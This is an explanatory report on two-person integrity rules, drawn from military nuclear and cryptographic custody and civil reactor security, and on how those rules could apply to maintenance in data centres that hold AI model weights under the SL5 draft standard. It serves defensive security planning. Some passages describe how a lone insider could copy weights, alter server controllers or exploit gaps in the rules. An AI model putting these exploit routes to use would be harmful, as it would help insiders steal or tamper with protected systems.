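# Two-person integrity rules for maintenance of sensitive computing facilities

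## What two-person integrity means and why maintenance needs it

Two-person integrity is a security rule that nobody may be alone with a critical asset. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles it, and each must understand the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The US armed forces developed such rules for nuclear weapons and for the secret keys that protect military communications. SL5, a draft security standard from 2026, would apply the rule to data centres that hold advanced AI models. Much of the work that brings people within arm's reach of the equipment there is maintenance, such as replacing failed parts, updating low-level software, and tracing faults in cabling and cooling.

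### The definition and its conditions

The usual US wording comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets common security rules for federal agencies that run classified and other national security systems. Its glossary defines two-person integrity as a system of storage and handling that prevents anyone from accessing certain "COMSEC keying material" alone (CNSS, 2015). At least two authorised people must be present, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task. COMSEC is short for communications security, and keying material means the secret values that operators load into encryption equipment. Both people must therefore be present, authorised and competent.

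Two people can both be present in a large hall without seeing each other. The related term "no-lone zone" rules this out. NIST's *no-lone zone (NLZ)*, an entry in the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a space that, whenever anyone is in it, must hold two or more suitably cleared people who stay within sight of each other. The definition comes from the 2022 edition of the CNSS glossary. A room does not comply if one person works behind a row of cabinets while the other waits by the door.

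Each of the two people needs their own authorisation. A visiting engineer from the manufacturer who lacks it does not count as one of the two, even if they know the machine better than anyone on the site.

Whether two people are competent to check each other's work depends on the task. A cooling engineer who would spot a wrongly opened valve at once may not know whether a colleague has pulled the right drive out of a server, so the same pair can satisfy the rule on one job and break it on the next. Competence is also the condition that machinery cannot check, because a door reader can count two valid badges but cannot test what their holders know.

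Two-person integrity covers storage as well as handling, because the asset also needs protection when the room is empty. A US Navy training text, *Two-Person Integrity*, lists the constant presence of two authorised people during handling, two combination locks on every container, and two locking devices plus a physical barrier on the equipment. No one person may hold both combinations. CNSS uses the term "split knowledge" for the general technique of dividing a secret among separate people or teams so that nobody knows the whole.

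The CNSS definitions do not strictly cover servers, because CNSS reserved "two-person integrity" for keying material and "two-person control" for communications security material in nuclear command and control. The definition in NIST's *two-person control* is slightly more demanding because it requires continuous surveillance and two people who are both familiar with the security requirements. DriveStrike's *Two-Person Integrity*, a software vendor's blog post, quotes a looser NIST definition that extends to any "certain material" but omits the competence condition. A data centre that adopted that text could comply by posting a second badge-holder who did not understand the work. Anyone extending the rule to computing equipment would do better to widen the list of assets and keep the competence condition.

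### Four practices that resemble it

Suppose a drive fails in a server that stores part of an AI model. A technician collects a replacement, unlocks the cabinet, removes the failed drive, installs the new one and takes the old one away for destruction. A dishonest technician working alone could keep the old drive and send a similar one to the shredder, remove a healthy drive instead of the failed one, or install a replacement that an accomplice has altered.

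When a drive is replaced under two-person integrity, a second authorised technician checks the new drive's serial number against the work order, watches the exchange and stays with the old drive until it is destroyed. This makes it much harder for one technician to install the wrong drive, tamper with the equipment during the exchange or take the old drive. It does not protect against a replacement that was altered before it reached the building, because two honest technicians could install it without knowing.

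A safety buddy has a different purpose, which is rescue. US workplace rules require firefighters who enter a burning building to go in at least in pairs, with at least two more standing by outside. The pair inside must keep in voice or visual contact, and if one has to leave, both must leave. One of the two outside must keep track of those inside, while the other may take on additional work, such as running the pump. Voice contact is enough for rescue, so a safety buddy in a data centre could fetch help from the next aisle if the technician got an electric shock, but would have no reason to look at a serial number. Firefighters may begin a rescue before the full team has assembled. A data centre must also allow for saving lives, but somebody must check the equipment afterwards, because an insider can stage an emergency.

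An escort guards only against wrongdoing by the visitor. If a site employee watches the manufacturer's engineer replace a drive, the employee may well stop the engineer from pocketing the old one, but nobody is there to stop the employee from doing so. The engineer does not know the site's procedures and has no standing to challenge a host, so the room fails the test because it holds only one authorised person, when it needs two in addition to the visitor. A guard at the door helps even less. CNSS counts a vault as attended when a trusted person sits at its entrance, even though a technician inside can be out of that person's sight for an hour.

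Separation of duties spreads a job over several people at different times. For example, one technician replaces a drive on Monday and an auditor compares serial numbers on Tuesday. If the auditor finds that a drive is missing, it could already be in another country. Copying is harder to detect because nothing goes missing. The US Navy learned this from John Walker, a communications specialist who sold secrets to the Soviet Union for 18 years, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2024). The papers were all still there when someone counted them. *An Analysis of the Systemic Security Weaknesses* (Heath, 2005), a US Army Command and General Staff College master's thesis on the Navy's broadcasts to its ships, concluded that the Navy's audit methods could not detect illicit copying "even in theory".

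Dual authorisation is the easiest of the four to confuse with the rule, partly because official wording blurs the two. NIST's definition of *dual authorization* is almost identical to the CNSS definition of two-person integrity, except that it covers "certain resources" and requires the two people's actions as well as their presence. Engineers generally use the term more narrowly, for a technical control that lets a command run only after two authorised people approve it. Two managers might have to approve a work order before a cabinet unlocks, but a technician who enters alone can then do physical work they never approved. Conversely, two people watching the cabinet cannot see an administrator who logs in from elsewhere and copies its data over the network. A site that wants to protect an AI model therefore needs both controls.

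### Why maintenance is the hard case

Most physical security works by spotting departures from routine. On an ordinary day, a guard would respond urgently to an open cabinet, an unfamiliar device, a storage medium leaving the building or a disabled alarm. During maintenance, these are all part of the job. A technician opens the cabinet to reach a fan, brings in spare parts in sealed boxes and takes failed drives away. To get a machine running again, the technician may also have to switch off a tamper sensor, suspend monitoring, or start the server from diagnostic software that bypasses its usual checks.

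An alarm is of little use here, because a theft and a repair would both set it off. A camera operator also learns little from seeing somebody with both hands inside a server, since the work order already led them to expect that. The person best placed to tell a theft from a repair knows which part should come out and stands close enough to read its label. Custody of paper keys was easier in this respect, because a second sailor needed little training to see a colleague remove an envelope from a safe. In hardware repair, the competence condition matters most and is also the most expensive to meet, because the second person has to be another technician.

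Faults also happen at unpredictable times. If a part fails at three in the morning, halting a costly computing job, and only one qualified person is on shift, managers have a genuine reason to let that person go in alone.

The Navy seems to have recognised the connection with repair work, since its training text, *Two-Person Integrity*, applies the rule to cryptographic maintenance manuals as well as keys. Walker himself repaired coding machines at the Navy's Crypto Repair School in Vallejo, California, in 1963, according to *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*, a 1985 press report. But he stole his material later, as a communications specialist and custodian of keys, so his case is evidence about people with authorised access in general and only loosely about technicians.

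### What a lone technician could reach

The most valuable things in an AI data centre are the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Large operators often encrypt the data and spread it over many drives, in which case one stolen drive may be worthless.

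When data is encrypted, protecting it depends on protecting the cryptographic keys. These keys decrypt stored data, protect traffic between machines and let a server confirm that its software is genuine. They may be in dedicated security hardware or in the memory of a running server. If the weights are encrypted but the keys are not well guarded, a second person is needed more in the room with the keys than in the room with the drives.

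Accelerators are the specialised chips, usually GPUs, used to train and run AI models. They are expensive enough that someone might steal them for the hardware alone. They also hold a model's weights in memory while it runs, often unencrypted, so working on a running machine is more sensitive than working on one without power.

Most servers have a small second computer on the main board, called a management controller. It has its own software and network connection, and it keeps working when the server is off. Administrators use it to restart the server, watch its screen or replace its low-level software remotely. Anyone who altered the controller could keep access to the server even after a complete reinstallation of all the software above it.

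A technician alone with this equipment could therefore carry off drives, chips or keys, or copy data and leave the originals in place. The technician could also make changes that are harder to notice, such as substituting a part, changing controller software, connecting two networks that should stay apart, or leaving a protection off after the repair. Breaking equipment takes the least skill, and damage to power or cooling can stop far more machines than the technician touches. The operator can replace a broken machine and rebuild an altered one once it is found, but nobody can recall a copied set of weights. This is the main argument for preventing the act rather than investigating it later.

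### What the second person changes

An insider, meaning someone with authorised access who could misuse it, can act without anyone's agreement when working alone. If a competent colleague is watching, the insider has to deceive, coerce or recruit them. To deceive the colleague, the insider must hide a wrong act from someone who knows what the right one looks like. Coercion has to keep working after the two separate, because a frightened colleague can still report the threat an hour later. To recruit the colleague, the insider must ask for help, and the request alone may lead to the insider's arrest.

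Suppose that one employee in a thousand would steal given the chance, and that managers pair people at random. A lone worker would be a thief one time in a thousand, while both members of a pair would be thieves about one time in a million. But about two pairs in a thousand would contain at least one thief, because twice as many people enter the room. Nearly all the remaining danger comes from pairs with one thief, where protection depends on whether the honest member is watching and understands what they see. If that person is bored or unqualified, the rule can leave a site slightly worse off than if one person worked alone.

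The one-in-a-million figure also depends on one person's dishonesty being independent of another's. Walker's ring is a counterexample. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation, he first took documents himself and then recruited a close friend, a brother and his son. *Ultra and the Walker Case* records that the friend, Jerry Whitworth, was also a Navy communications specialist with access to cryptographic material. He was the sort of colleague whom a two-person rule might have paired with Walker. Collusion of this kind is the rule's known limit, though it carries a risk for the conspirators, because each person who knows of a plot can give it away. A reader of a Schneier (2005) blog post quoted Heath's finding that the FBI caught the ring only because Walker's ex-wife turned him in.

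### Where the rule came from

Two-person rules are best known from nuclear weapons. In a Minuteman missile crew, two officers must agree that a launch order is valid. Each can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the verification codes, and the slots for their launch keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. The US Air Force calls its version the Two-Person Concept. The same reasoning spread to the custody of cryptographic keys. The Air Force applies two-person integrity to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them.

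It is hard to establish whether the Walker case prompted the Navy's rule for keys, but the need for one was clear. Heath asked in her thesis abstract, reprinted in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009), why the system had been "completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone". Former Navy radiomen have complained that she described the wrong encryption machine, but one of them conceded that her security argument still held because Walker had also sold the keys to the right one.

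The most direct testimony on the rule comes from a retired Navy cryptologist who commented as "Boyd" under the 2005 Schneier post. He recalled that after Walker's arrest, cryptographic materials required two-person control and were kept in a safe within a safe. Commands divided their staff into two groups, one with the combination to the outer lock and the other with the combination to the inner. He called the result a "scheduling nightmare". His account is first-hand, but he wrote it from memory twenty years later, and nobody can check his identity.

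The records of 1985 only partly fit this account. When Navy Secretary John Lehman announced new safeguards that June, The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* listed strict enforcement of an existing rule that two people attend the destruction of secret documents, but no new rule about keys. The Pentagon also set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, which Guidry (1985), in *Codes protected poorly, Pentagon panel warns*, explicitly tied to the Walker case. In *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), the commission found that many parts of the department ignored the requirement for two witnesses when destroying Top Secret papers. It recommended that employees not work alone where Top Secret material was used or stored, though department heads could grant waivers, and it listed the presence of two people as one of three ways to control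 photocopying. For cryptographic material, it proposed tighter vetting, including consent to polygraph tests, but did not propose requiring a second person. The commission declined to cite the espionage cases as the basis for any specific recommendation, to avoid disrupting the prosecutions.

Some two-person rules therefore existed before the arrests, and people were breaking them. The case most likely led the Navy to extend two-person custody to more key material and to enforce it more strictly. Boyd's recollection supports this, but it cannot show that the rule began then.

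An older US defence control, PESP-1, extended the two-person rule from safes to computer rooms. As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *PESP-1 Workplace Security Procedures*, it required procedures for the proper handling and storage of information, such as end-of-day checks, unannounced checks and, "where appropriate", a two-person rule "within the computing facility". It covered classified and sensitive systems and was meant to prevent unauthorised access, copying and distribution. Each agency and facility had to decide in its own operating procedures when a second person was appropriate, and the control did not specify what that person had to know.

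## How nuclear and military units apply the rule

The U.S. Air Force's eight-page *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), usually cited as AFI 91-104, set out the Two-Person Concept, the Air Force's name for the rule. It applied to every unit that operated, maintained, guarded or moved nuclear weapons or their critical components, which are specially certified parts such as a missile's guidance set. The first half covered the presence of two people, and the second half covered seals. The document's replacement, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), or AFI 91-101, keeps most of the wording and adds detail.

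### Setting up the zone and the team

Under AFI 91-104, each unit had to identify its no-lone zones, limit entry to qualified people, and enforce the two-person rule inside. Since 2020, units have also had to mark the zones, but only at entry points inside a facility. The U.S. Air Force forbids external signs that identify an area, aircraft or building as requiring two people, presumably because they would show a thief where to go.

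Everyone receives a briefing before entering. For workers, it covers the planned job, the applicable no-lone zones, the location of weapons or critical components inside them, and emergency procedures. The location matters because a technician who does not know which cabinet holds the protected part cannot tell when a colleague has come too close to it.

A team consists of at least two people, each of whom must meet five requirements:

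- They hold certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, the vetting scheme for nuclear work.
- They know the surety requirements of the task. (Surety is the military's word for safety, security and control together.)
- They can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure.
- They have completed nuclear surety training.
- Their unit has designated them for the task.

Since 2020, a commander has also had to authorise each member, and a supervisor has had to verify that the member meets the requirements. Several requirements depend on the task, so a general pass to the building is not enough. An instructor leads the training, which staff repeat every 15 months. It ends in a closed-book test of at least 20 questions with a pass mark of 80 percent, and anyone who fails must retrain and take a different test. The tests cover topics such as security, reporting and the two-person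 rule itself. They cannot show whether someone would notice a wrongly connected cable, so the supervisor must judge that.

Once work starts, the team must maintain the rule until authorised people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. A member who sees a wrong act must take "immediate, positive steps" to stop it and must report it to a supervisor at once. A military member who fails to intervene commits an offence under military law. A private data centre could discipline or dismiss an employee for the same failure, but could not prosecute them.

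The person who controls the entrance cannot count as one of the two people inside. The U.S. Air Force gave no reason for this in 2013, but the likely reason is that a person at the door cannot see the repair. The two-person rule also applies to the people controlling the entrance, so that one person at the gate cannot let in a lone accomplice. Read literally, the rule requires two people at a staffed entrance in addition to the two inside.

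Someone unqualified for a team may enter only to perform a specific task, and only with a two-person team as escort. The smallest permitted party is therefore three, since with a single escort nobody qualified would be watching the escort. The Air Force wrote in 2013 that escorts "should" be able to detect incorrect acts, and changed this to "must" in 2020.

### What counts as a violation

A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, weapon system or critical component. If one technician steps out to take a call while the other stays beside an open missile, the pair has broken the rule even if the second technician never touches the missile.

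The U.S. Air Force now defines opportunity as the time and physical proximity needed to tamper or do damage. Investigators can often establish both from a door log and a floor plan, without proving what the person did or intended. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) similarly defines access as being close enough to a weapon to have the opportunity to tamper with it.

When a unit loses two-person control of a critical component, it must also verify again that the component works as certified. An improperly stored component loses its certification unless investigators can positively rule out tampering, and finding no sign of tampering is not enough. A data centre that adopted this principle would treat a server as suspect after any violation of the rule until somebody had checked it.

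The same test of opportunity applies when team members lose sight of each other. In a group of three or more, one person may go somewhere out of view, such as a lavatory inside the zone (the Air Force's example), if they could not affect the weapon from there and the others know where they are and why. A momentary breach does not count if nobody had the opportunity to do anything wrong. A team member may also be "briefly out of sight" for a specific task if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible.

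The Air Force's allowance for a team member to be out of sight is hard to apply. It sets no time limit, and a technician in a cramped space beside a weapon may be out of sight but still within reach of it. In context, the allowance seems to cover only cases where the hidden person could do no harm, but a team in a hurry could read it as permission to work unobserved. It is also looser than the CNSS definition of a no-lone zone, which requires people to stay within sight of each other. A site writing its own rule would do better to list the tasks that make observation impossible and require an inspection after each one.

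### Permitted deviations

AFI 91-104 allowed deviations from the two-person rule only if the safety rules for a particular weapon system authorised them or an emergency immediately threatened people's safety or the weapon's security. War exercises did not count as emergencies. Since 2020, units have had to report any emergency deviation to their weapons safety office.

The 2020 instruction added a third deviation, for maintenance at Minuteman III launch control centres, which applies only once all critical components are out of the centre. This deviation is the best guide to what the Air Force will accept in place of a second observer. One qualified person monitors the door of a service lift room, and two combination locks secure the entrance. The remaining steps depend on whether the person at the door knows one of the combinations.

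If they do, the maintenance team holds the other one. The team must also seal the door with a numbered wire loop from the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for US military cryptography. The team confirms the seal's number with somebody off site when closing the seal and again when deliberately breaking it. The team receives its seals daily and may not keep unused ones on site. A lone person who opened the door would therefore have no spare seal to replace the broken one, and a substitute brought from elsewhere would have the wrong number.

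If the person at the door knows neither combination, the maintenance team divides both combinations among its own members and does not need the seal. Any departure from either procedure is a violation.

The original wording for the first procedure referred to a monitor who held "at least one" combination, which could suggest that holding both was acceptable. The U.S. Air Force (2020) amended the text in April 2022. DAFI 91-101, as it is now numbered, refers to one combination and states that no team member may know both.

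### Seals and the evidence of tampering

The Air Force seals some items because a weapon's safety rules require it, and others to protect a component's certification during storage or transit. A wire seal connects to a switch, cover, handle or lever, and breaks or deforms if someone tampers with it. Some wire seals are soft metal that a technician crimps with a distinctive die, while others lock irreversibly and have a unique number. The Air Force also uses tamper detection indicators, which show whether anyone has activated a component or reached its interior. Some indicators can be checked by eye, and others need special equipment.

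Under AFI 91-104, only a two-person team could install a seal or verify that it was intact. People other than the installers had to store and account for the seals, dies and indicators. Without that separation, an installer could open a cover, break the seal and fit a new one from stock. Units also had to account for the remains of used indicators and destroy the distinctive marks on crimped seals after removal, so that no one could reuse or copy them. The U.S. Air Force kept all these requirements in 2020.

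The team verifies a seal immediately after installing it. On aircraft, it also checks the seal before and after any work nearby, although crews responding to an alert check it only afterwards. Units inspect seals periodically on loaded aircraft, on missile systems and on components in storage or transit. Because an intact seal may still be the wrong one, the U.S. Air Force in 2013 also required maintenance staff and crews to be trained to recognise the seals' markings or serial numbers.

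When somebody finds a broken seal, the unit must investigate and keep control of the system until it has resolved the matter. It then checks the system's integrity and reseals the system only if it passes. A new seal on an unexamined system would make any tampering harder to find. Since 2020, a seal broken by accident during authorised work has not required a mishap report. A dishonest technician could use that exemption to pass off a deliberate break as an accident, which is one reason to have a competent colleague watch the work.

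The Air Force uses two-person control and seals to cover each other's weaknesses. Two people can stop a wrong act while it is under way, but they cannot watch a stored part for months. Seals can stay on the part for as long as necessary, although they only show afterwards that something happened. The Air Force allows wire seals only inside no-lone zones. For critical components in storage, it accepts either an approved tamper detection indicator or a reinforced vault or container in a no-lone zone. Every entrance to that zone must have locks that one person cannot open alone, and motion and door detectors must report to a continuously staffed remote post.

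The U.S. Air Force does not allow indicators to replace people where an operational code that cannot be overwritten passes through the component, or where a code device has no procedure for removing it from certified use. It does not explain why, but the likely reason is that finding a breach helps only if the unit can then cancel whatever the intruder obtained. The same reasoning applies to model weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

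### Which nuclear rules are in force

The U.S. Air Force replaced AFI 91-104, now cancelled, with AFI 91-101 on 26 March 2020. The new document combined four instructions and parts of a fifth, and the 2022 amendment renumbered it DAFI 91-101. The Air Force marks most of its two-person provisions "T-0", which means that only an authority outside the Air Force can waive them.

The stated aim has also changed. In 2013 it was to "make sure" that a lone individual could not perform an incorrect act, and now it is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is more realistic because a second person cannot guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

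The Department of Defense reissued its policy as DoD Instruction 3150.02 on 17 December 2024, cancelling a 2013 directive. The instruction mainly assigns responsibilities and leaves detailed two-person procedures to the services. Existing service rules, including the Air Force's, stay in force until the services publish revised ones.

The reissue changed one of the department's four basic standards for nuclear weapons. That standard previously required "adequate security". It now requires measures against unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means", so it covers remote as well as physical tampering.

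The department also kept its ban on people with "Sigma 14" access joining a two-person team that could have access to a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how somebody might cause an unauthorised nuclear detonation, and the ban keeps people who have that information from also having physical access. A computing site could apply the same idea to staff who know how to defeat its alarms.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), amended in May 2021, ranks between the policy and the service rules, and the 2024 instruction still refers to it. The manual requires the services to inspect every unit that stores, assembles, maintains or transports nuclear weapons, normally at least once every 24 months. Commanders use the results to decide whether a unit may work with the weapons.

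### Custody of cryptographic keys

The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) distinguished two levels of strictness in military key custody. Two-person integrity required two authorised people to handle a Top Secret key together when opening the safe, moving the key, loading it into a machine or destroying it. A no-lone zone required only that two authorised people be in the common area, for example around equipment that already held a paper key. Loading or changing a key always required two-person integrity.

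This distinction would suit a server room. It may be enough that nobody is in the room alone while the machines run undisturbed, but once somebody opens a cabinet, both people need to focus on the same job.

Like the Navy, the Air Force required two locks with split combinations for storage. Each unit kept a written list of who had access to each combination, and each lock had its own check sheet. For emergencies, the unit kept a central record of the combinations, each in a separate package. Under a U.S. Army pamphlet for units in Europe, staff labelled the two sides of the check sheet "RED" and "BLUE" so that each team initialled only for its own part. This resembles the arrangement of inner and outer safes that the retired Navy cryptologist "Boyd" described.

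Under the 1997 rules, one cleared person could carry a Top Secret key locally if it was still in the NSA's protective packaging. On arrival, a second person had to inspect the packaging for tampering and record the inspection on the receipt. Where a mobile or continuously staffed site could not install the required built-in lock, someone who did not know the combination could stand guard. In both cases, another control made up for the missing one. In tactical situations, however, the Air Force dropped the two-person handling requirement and relied on vetting.

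ATP 6-02.75, a more recent techniques manual (U.S. Army, 2020), keeps the CNSS definition. Two people sign for a Top Secret key when they receive it, and a destruction official and a witness must both stay until they have finished destroying it. The manual lists loss of two-person integrity as a reportable incident, alongside loss of the key material. As with nuclear weapons, staff do not need evidence that anyone copied anything to report a lapse. Commanders may modify the rule in combat zones and tactical situations.

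The Army also relaxes its training requirement when staff are short. If a key account lacks three fully trained managers, the commander may appoint up to two alternates who have the necessary clearance but have not completed the training. They serve only as the second person during Top Secret transactions and may not have ordinary log-in accounts on the key management system. This restriction limits the harm they could do but does not help them notice harm by someone else. The Army's definition requires both people to be able to detect a wrong procedure, but the manual does not explain how an untrained alternate would do so. A data centre with too few technicians on the night shift would also be tempted to use an untrained second person.

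Such concessions are less risky for keys than for model weights because the military can replace a key. When there is substantial evidence that a key has been compromised, the authority in charge of it normally orders an early change. An enemy may still be able to read messages it has already recorded, but the stolen key will not decrypt messages sent after the change.

The U.S. Army also inspects cryptographic devices for tampering on delivery, when units hand them in for maintenance, and when responsibility for them changes. Inspectors look for missing or loose screws, bent or scratched metal plates, and cut or discoloured labels. They need to know the equipment well enough to tell a fault from an attack, because some devices signal tampering if they lose external power while their internal battery is dead, and disconnecting a device for inspection can erase its key.

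The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) governs key accounts in the Navy, Marine Corps, Coast Guard and Military Sealift Command. It has separate provisions for account managers, local users and equipment that already holds a key, and it requires that violations be reported. A separate instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff governs the sealed authentication material under two-person control, which the Navy policy does not cover.

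### The looser rule for Top Secret documents

The military has also used the name "two-person integrity" for a weaker rule about Top Secret documents. *Security Checks*, an undated Navy training text, describes the policy for areas where employees can reach such material and calls it less stringent than the requirement for communications security material. The policy allows one person to be left alone briefly during normal duty hours. The two people do not need equal access to the material, and the area does not have to be a no-lone zone.

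The exemption makes the rule much easier to follow in an office, where people leave the room all day. It would not suit a server room, because a brief period may be enough to remove a drive or attach a device. A site that promises "two-person integrity" in a contract or security plan should therefore state which version it means.

### Civil nuclear sites

Civil nuclear operators require a second person more selectively. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) physical protection rules, in section 73.55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator of a power reactor must have an insider mitigation programme that combines vetting, fitness-for-duty checks, cyber security and physical protection. If the operator receives credible information about a threat to the site, it must impose a two-person, line-of-sight rule in vital areas, which contain the equipment most important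 to preventing a radiation release. At other times, an authorised worker may enter alone.

Reactor operators apply a form of dual authorisation at all times. Each site has two alarm stations, and an operator in one cannot disable a sensor or unlock a vital-area door unless the operator in the other knows and agrees. Maintenance often requires these actions, so a technician and a single dishonest alarm operator could not easily arrange an unmonitored visit.

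Escort rules at reactors are also looser than the Air Force's. One escort may supervise up to five visitors in a vital area, or ten in the wider protected area, as long as the escort can still observe and control them. The escort must know what the visitors are allowed to do.

The NRC is stricter with sites that hold at least a set quantity of weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. Section 73.46 requires a team of at least two people to pack material for shipment and verify the contents of each container. Before containers of contaminated waste leave, a team of two must also scan and seal them, and neither member may have access to the areas where staff process or store the material. This prevents anyone who could have hidden material in the waste from clearing the container. A data centre could use the same separation when it sends failed drives for destruction.

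These are the NRC's rules as of early 2025. An executive order in May 2025 directed the commission to revise its regulations, including those on reactor security, so operators should check the current text before borrowing from it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its 2011 recommendations on the protection of nuclear material and facilities, describes the two-person rule as requiring at least two authorised and knowledgeable people to be present who can verify that the work is authorised. It lists the rule as one way to keep occupied inner areas under constant surveillance. In separate guidance on insiders, the agency explains that they can use their access, authority and knowledge to bypass barriers built against outsiders. IAEA guidance is advisory, and each state decides how to put it into law.

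Reactors may be able to allow lone work because a saboteur would usually have to defeat more than one of their independent safety systems. Copying a key or a set of model weights may take only one successful act, so in this respect the rooms that hold them are more like a weapons vault than like most of a power station.

### The regimes compared

A dash in the table means that the rule as described above sets no specific condition.

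| Regime | Presence | Competence | Escort | Exceptions | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force nuclear weapons | Two authorised people until relieved or the weapon is secure | Both can promptly detect a wrong act in the task | Two-person team for each unqualified worker | Weapon safety rules, emergencies and one launch-centre procedure | Any lone opportunity to tamper |
| Military Top Secret keys | Two people handle the key together, and nobody is alone in a no-lone zone | Both can detect a wrong procedure, but the Army allows a partly trained second person | – | Tactical use, sealed packages and waivers | Any loss of two-person integrity |
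| Top Secret documents | Two people, but not continuously | – | – | Brief lone periods in duty hours | – |
| US power reactors | Two people in line of sight in vital areas after a credible threat | Escorts know what work visitors may do | One escort for up to five visitors in a vital area | Lone work in normal conditions | Specified security events go to the NRC |
| IAEA recommendations | Constant surveillance of occupied inner areas, for example by two people | Both are knowledgeable | – | Other means of surveillance | National rules apply |

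## Choosing which rooms and jobs need two people

Operators of AI data centres have no counterpart to the Air Force's nuclear instruction, which provides for marked zones and defines a violation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), concluded that the field still lacks established standards, guidelines and best practices. Anyone setting up a two-person rule for maintenance therefore has to work out which rooms and jobs it covers. The most specific starting point is the SL5 draft, named after a scale of security levels that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in 2024.

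### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, grades a site by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, who led the RAND work, describes the levels as thresholds and proposes a national programme to reach the highest. In outline, a site at each level can probably stop the following attackers:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals who attack opportunistically and spend only moderate effort on any one target.
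- **SL3:** organised criminal groups and insiders.
- **SL4:** the most capable state agencies in their ordinary operations.
- **SL5:** the same agencies when the site is a top priority for them.

The threats at SL3 already include insiders, so a site has reason to worry about a technician working alone well before it expects a foreign intelligence service to target it. At SL5, the technician may be working for such a service.

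Companies do not publish their levels, so it is hard to say where they stand on this scale. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the group behind the SL5 draft, informally estimated in a May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have had some SL4 protections. That estimate is too old to describe any particular company now.

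### The SL5 draft and its presence rule

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a standard for the top level, written for the SL5 Task Force. Version 0.1 was published in March 2026, and the online edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026) is marked as updated on 4 June. The task force is a non-profit group within the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

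Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could easily afford to bribe two technicians, though either might report the offer.

The task force wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers mainly what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. It is written as a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It acknowledges senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but states that this does not imply their endorsement. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the authors, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI developers. These prototypes may give the first practical evidence of how the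 two-person rule affects repairs.

The draft divides a site into zones according to where protected information may be handled. A Red Zone is a hardened area where staff may process or store protected information. It must contain all the hardware on the protected network and every place from which people use that network. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information. Red Zones contain Weight Enclaves, the isolated systems with direct access to the model weights, which are used for training and other work on the weights. Each enclave must stay within a single facility, such as one building complex.

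The presence rule covers the whole Red Zone. Only people with SenL-5, the highest of five vetting levels, may enter unescorted, and "two authorized individuals must be present at all times". A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort everyone else, including suppliers' engineers, and the site must log what the escorted people do. The protected network may extend to offices in other cities, so the rule would apply to a researcher working late at a terminal as well as to a technician in a server hall.

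The phrase "at all times" is ambiguous, but it probably doesn't require two people to sit in an empty room all night, because the draft also calls for motion detectors inside Red Zones and refers to storage in unoccupied areas. It is also unclear whether both people need SenL-5 clearance, or whether a visitor's escort can be the only SenL-5 holder in the room.

The rule as written also does not require the two people to see each other or to understand the job. The draft calls it "two-person integrity" and cites the CNSS glossary elsewhere, so the glossary's competence condition may be intended, but a site should not rely on that. It would be safer to require that whenever anyone is in the zone, at least two SenL-5 holders, not counting any visitor, are there and in sight of each other, and that each can recognise a wrong act.

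A company's chief security officer or site security manager would certify compliance. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The certifying official may also be responsible for keeping the site's computers running, and requiring two people for each repair makes that slightly harder.

### Official standards and legal duties

America's AI Action Plan, the US government's 2025 AI policy programme, calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST is developing them and scheduled a workshop on them for July 2026. An early NIST agenda (2026) listed talks on the SL5 draft, an SL3 standard from RAND and a standards framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The final NIST agenda (2026) added a talk on "AI705", which would adapt the US intelligence agencies' construction rules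 for secure rooms to AI data centres. The SL5 draft already borrows from those rules.

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson appeared the same month, with comments open until 25 September. It covers the computing environment, meaning how people and programs reach, manage and store AI workloads. It calls insiders a critical risk and recommends that a human give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into service. But it leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative. A rule about who may be in a room would probably fit better in that initiative.

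Private companies can choose whether to follow the NIST and SL5 drafts, so neither legally requires them to keep two people in a room. Other laws may still apply to a particular site. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a mix of state and sector-specific rules for safety-critical AI systems, and criticizes the lack of a federal agency responsible for leading the response to attacks on data centres. A customer could also make a two-person rule binding through a contract, which should set out the conditions in full because the SL5 wording leaves so much open.

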